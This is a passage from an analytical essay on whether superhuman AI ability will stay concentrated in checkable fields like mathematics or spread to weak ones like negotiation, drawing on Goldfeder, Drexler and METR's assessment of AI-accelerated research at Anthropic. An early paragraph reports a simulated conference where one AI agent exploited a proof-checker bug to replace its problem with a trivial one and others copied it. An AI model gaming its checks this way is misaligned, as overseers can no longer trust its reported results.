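4. Some tasks have to wait for experiments or for people, however capable the AI is.

The first premise is true of proofs and programs, which a computer can check. But developers can also pay people to rate answers, or have another model grade them against a list of criteria. GPT-4 out-argued ordinary people in online debates even though no program could have scored its arguments.

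A system under strong pressure to raise its score tends to find the flaws in looser scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some objected and tried to alert the organisers. If agents can cheat in mathematics, where checks are strictest, they can probably cheat more easily where the score is a judge's opinion. Looser scoring may therefore raise an ability to about the judges' level, but it is much less likely to raise it far beyond that.

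On the second premise, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that training a network on one task can make it worse at another. This "negative transfer" happens when tasks compete for the network's limited capacity or require opposite changes to its connections. But training on one task can also help with others that share its structure.

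Evidence from recent models does not show which effect is larger. Kinniment and colleagues saw AI-designed evaluations improve from clearly inadequate to borderline. That progress could have transferred from mathematics and programming, or the companies could have trained their models on similar work. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the companies do not publish enough detail about their training tasks.

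Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, proposes a deeper limit on transfer. Models learn concepts from text that people wrote, and he doubts that they can form new ones from raw observations. A model trained only on texts from before Newton, with no calculus and no concept of electromagnetism, would probably not arrive at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, AI will be superhuman mainly where speed and memory are enough. But getting from pre-Newtonian physics to relativity took many scientists more than two centuries, so a fairer test would give a large group of models instruments and a long time.

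The fourth premise is true but supports less than it seems to. An AI can propose a biological mechanism in seconds, but confirming it takes as long as the cells take to grow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a delay caused by people, in which Claude produced so much code at Anthropic that human review became the slowest step. But human scientists also have to wait for their results, so an AI could still be better than they are at choosing and designing experiments.

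An AI learns more slowly when it has to wait longer for feedback. A system that learns from five-year clinical trials gets two rounds of feedback in a decade, while one that learns from machine-checked proofs can get a new round within minutes. Running thousands of trials at once would provide more data in each round but no additional rounds.

### What "no free lunch" implies

Goldfeder and colleagues support the third premise partly with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Chollet also relied on this theorem.

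A small example shows why no method can beat the others on average across all possible problems. There are eight possible sequences of three binary digits. One method predicts that the third digit will be the same as the second, and another predicts that it will be different. Each method is right for four of the eight sequences. But if the digits stand for wet and dry days in a place where tomorrow's weather is the same as today's 70% of the time, the first method is right 70% of the time and the second 30%.

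The theorem therefore implies that a method does well only if its assumptions fit the problems it is used on, but not that medicine and law need different assumptions. It also gives specialists no advantage, because their average performance over all possible problems is no better than anyone else's. How many useful fields one set of assumptions can serve is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

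Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with a fixed amount of effort has less for each task as it takes on more of them, and that each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks approaches infinity. This assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others.

Suppose instead that reaching expert level at any task takes 100 units of training, of which 80 teach things that every task needs, such as language and logic. Ten specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while one model that learned the common part once would need 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. If the common part were only 20 units, the single model would need 20 + 10 × 80 = 820, and a modest amount of negative transfer could cancel that advantage. In both cases, someone who needs only one task does best with a specialist, which needs 100 units. The third premise can therefore be true for a laboratory that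 studies only proteins and false for a company that sells AI to everyone.

AlphaFold is the paper's main example of a successful specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry could match it, unless the system had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. This exception is important because some leading models already route inputs to different parts of the network, and their users would still call them general. Mathematics is also a counterexample, since Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general model that also writes software and answers letters.

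### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people do not notice what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is excellent at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that beats him.

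Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, but neither shows whether a single system could be superintelligent, because that requires outperforming people only on the tasks that people do.

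The paper proposes replacing the concept of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they cannot do. It would measure such a system by how quickly it learns new tasks rather than by how many it has mastered.

One system can rank above another on coverage but below it on speed of learning. Suppose System A beats experts at 90 of 100 tasks but needs a year to learn each of the others. System B beats them at none but needs only a week to learn each one. After two years, B would beat experts at all 100 tasks and A at only 92.

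Measuring learning speed avoids an endless list of benchmarks, but it still requires the choices that cause problems for other definitions. Testers have to pick the tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which ones are useful. Testers also need a score at which learning counts as complete, and tasks the system has not seen, because a familiar task would seem to take no time to learn.

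The definition emphasises specialisation but is still very broad. A system that could learn to outperform people at any human task, and remembered what it learned, would eventually outperform them at every one. It would then be as broad as a superintelligence, though it might not exceed people by as much. The dispute with those who expect general AI is therefore partly about the word "general" and partly about how to build such a system. Goldfeder and colleagues favour a variety of specialised models and modules over a single design.

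### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, developed another version of the case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His model, called comprehensive AI services, treats advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources.

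AI development also consists of such tasks, so AI services can take over that work. When someone needs an ability that no service has, the development services build a new service that has it. Together, the services could eventually do nearly everything people can do, and do it better, without any single service having to be general or pursue long-term goals of its own.

Events since 2019 partly fit this picture. AI now does much of the work of AI development as bounded tasks, as Drexler expected, but developers have mostly trained one broad model and adapted it to many uses. Genewein and colleagues note that the "specialists" in today's groups of AI agents are often the same general model with different instructions. These groups benefit more from working in parallel than from differences in skill.

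If people can give a collection of narrow systems under one coordinator any task and get back a result, the collection counts as one general system under a definition based on performance. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because they do worse than one brain in many fields, but a fast enough collection of AI systems might not have that weakness.

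One way to test whether a collection of specialists is really broad is to give it a task that none of them can do. A coordinator that can only choose among existing specialists will fail, but one that can have a new specialist built, as in Drexler's model, may succeed after a delay. Under a definition with a time limit, the collection qualifies only if that delay is short enough.

The other kind of job needs several skills together. Suppose a job passes through six specialists in turn, and each of the five handovers preserves everything relevant 95% of the time. All five handovers succeed only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so even a collection of perfect specialists could fail at almost a quarter of such jobs. AI systems may lose less in handovers than people do, because they can pass on complete records. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every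 employee.

### The case for spread

The argument that superhuman ability will spread to most fields has three premises:

1. A model that predicts text better improves at many abilities at once.
2. Digital minds have advantages over people that apply to any task.
3. AI research is one of AI's strong fields, so AI can work on its own weaknesses.

The first premise fits the strong general factor in benchmark scores. Text covers medicine, contracts and family quarrels, so a model that predicts all of it better has probably learned more about each. But pretraining on such text now has a smaller role. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages, which often use artificial tasks and carefully selected data, have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. These stages improve whatever skills developers choose to train. Improvement in other fields depends on transfer,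 which is also the uncertain part of the case for concentration.

For the second premise, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that grow as computers improve:

| Advantage | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or following more lines of thought at once |
| Memory | Memorising large parts of the internet |
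| Independence from hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running |
| Exact copying | Duplicating an AI along with everything it has learned |
| Sharing experience | Letting many copies learn from what each one did |

Most of these advantages multiply an ability the system already has. For example, running a thousand copies of a system that negotiates poorly lets it hold a thousand negotiations at once, but doesn't make it a better negotiator.

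Sharing experience is different, because then adding copies could make each one more skilled. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If that many copies each held one negotiation a day and pooled what they learned, they would gain as much experience in a day as 30 people gain in careers of 1,000 negotiations each. Today's models cannot learn continuously in this way. The copies would also need to know which negotiations had gone well, and the people they negotiated with would still limit how fast each negotiation went.

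The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because only it explains how AI could overcome a weakness that better prediction and more copies do not fix. One reason to doubt it is that research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that a company could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers away from other work. But those researchers would still need computing power for their experiments and might have to compete with each other for it.

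### Testing the third premise at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

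After October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If both figures are right, scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without the use of AI.

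Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. Users of its strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the figures were accurate, they would not imply an equal speedup in AI progress, because experiments and computing power do not speed up along with the staff. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the best guess is that making labour four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast.

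Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work was at AL5.

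The estimate comes from internal records such as Slack messages, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. The estimate also measures work rather than progress, so Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while people supplied nearly all the important ideas. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

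Together, these figures are good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but almost none that the gains extend to the abilities where AI is weak. The index METR used measures performance on tasks that are easy to check, so it could have shown the same acceleration even if AI had not improved at negotiation at all. Epoch AI separately found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up. METR also noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the comparison exaggerates the change.

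Human or AI researchers can improve an AI's weak ability only if they can tell which changes help. Long-term memory should be a fairly easy target, because tests of it already exist and a new design might fix it. Philosophical judgement is much harder, because nobody has a reliable way to score it beyond the human level. Whether superintelligence spreads to AI's weak abilities or stays concentrated in its strong ones therefore depends on whether researchers find good ways to score the weak ones.

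### Superhuman performance field by field

There is also a middle position, in which AI becomes superhuman in one field at a time and eventually in all of them. By the time its weakest ability reaches human level, the others are far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues partly agree, since they expect the first AGI to be superhuman already on many tasks.

A hypothetical example shows how long the uneven period could last. It uses the AI Futures Project's unit, with the median professional at 0, the best human at 1 and the threshold for superintelligence at 3.

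| Ability | Level in 2026 | Gain per year | Reaches the best human (1) | Reaches superintelligence (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2026 | 2028 |
| Software | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2027 | 2031 |
| Experimental science | 0.0 | 0.25 | 2030 | 2038 |
| Negotiation | −1.0 | 0.2 | 2036 | 2046 |

The uneven period lasts ten years, from when the first ability matches the best human to when the last one does. When negotiation, the last, reaches that level in 2036, mathematics is at 11, software at 5.5 and experimental science at 2.5. If superintelligence requires all four abilities to reach 3, it arrives in 2046, although the system has been superintelligent at mathematics since 2028.

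Faster AI research can change this history in several ways, depending on which abilities it speeds up.

| What speeds up | Uneven period | Mathematics when negotiation reaches 1 | All four at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 11 | 2046 |
| All four abilities, twofold from 2026 | 5 years | 11 | 2036 |
| Only mathematics and software, twofold from 2026 | 10 years | 21 | 2046 |
| Only science and negotiation, fourfold from 2028 | 4 years | 5 | mid-2032 |

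If every rate doubles, the system passes through the same levels in half the time, so the uneven period is half as long but just as uneven. If only mathematics and software speed up, the system becomes more uneven and superintelligence does not arrive any sooner. METR's results fit both cases, because its index mostly covers the strong fields. The last row is the case for spread, in which AI's research ability is used to improve its weak fields.

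Assuming steady gains in these units is a simplification, because some abilities may have a ceiling and others may stall for years until someone finds a new method. If negotiation improved by only 0.05 units a year, the uneven period would last 40 years, and the middle position would for most purposes be the same as the view that concentration is lasting.

### Predictions for the next few years

The three positions imply different observations, though few of their supporters have committed themselves to specific predictions.

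| Observation | Lasting concentration | Spread | Field by field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in weak abilities | Stays slow while strong fields accelerate | Speeds up soon after AI research does | Continues, but more slowly than in strong fields |
| Best system for a new scientific task | A specialist | A general model | Either, depending on the field |
| Extra training in mathematics alone | Little gain elsewhere | Clear gains in most fields | Gains in related fields |
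| Once AI leads most AI research | Weak abilities still lag far behind | Weak abilities catch up within a few years | Weak abilities pass people one by one |

The last row may become testable soon. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Two measurements six months apart are weak evidence for such a forecast. But if it comes true and AI is still only borderline at designing evaluations in 2029, the third premise of the case for spread will look much weaker. If AI has instead become better than experts at that kind of work, it will be hard to argue that its skill is confined to fields where computers can check the answers.

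*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out beforehand. It also concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast how automated AI research will develop.

A company could test now whether extra training in mathematics makes a model better at negotiation. It could take three copies of the model, give one more training in mathematics, give another the same amount of training in negotiation, and leave the third unchanged. Experienced negotiators would then bargain with all three without knowing which was which. Comparing the trained copies with the unchanged one would show how much training in negotiation improved the model's bargaining, and how much of that improvement training in mathematics could produce through transfer.
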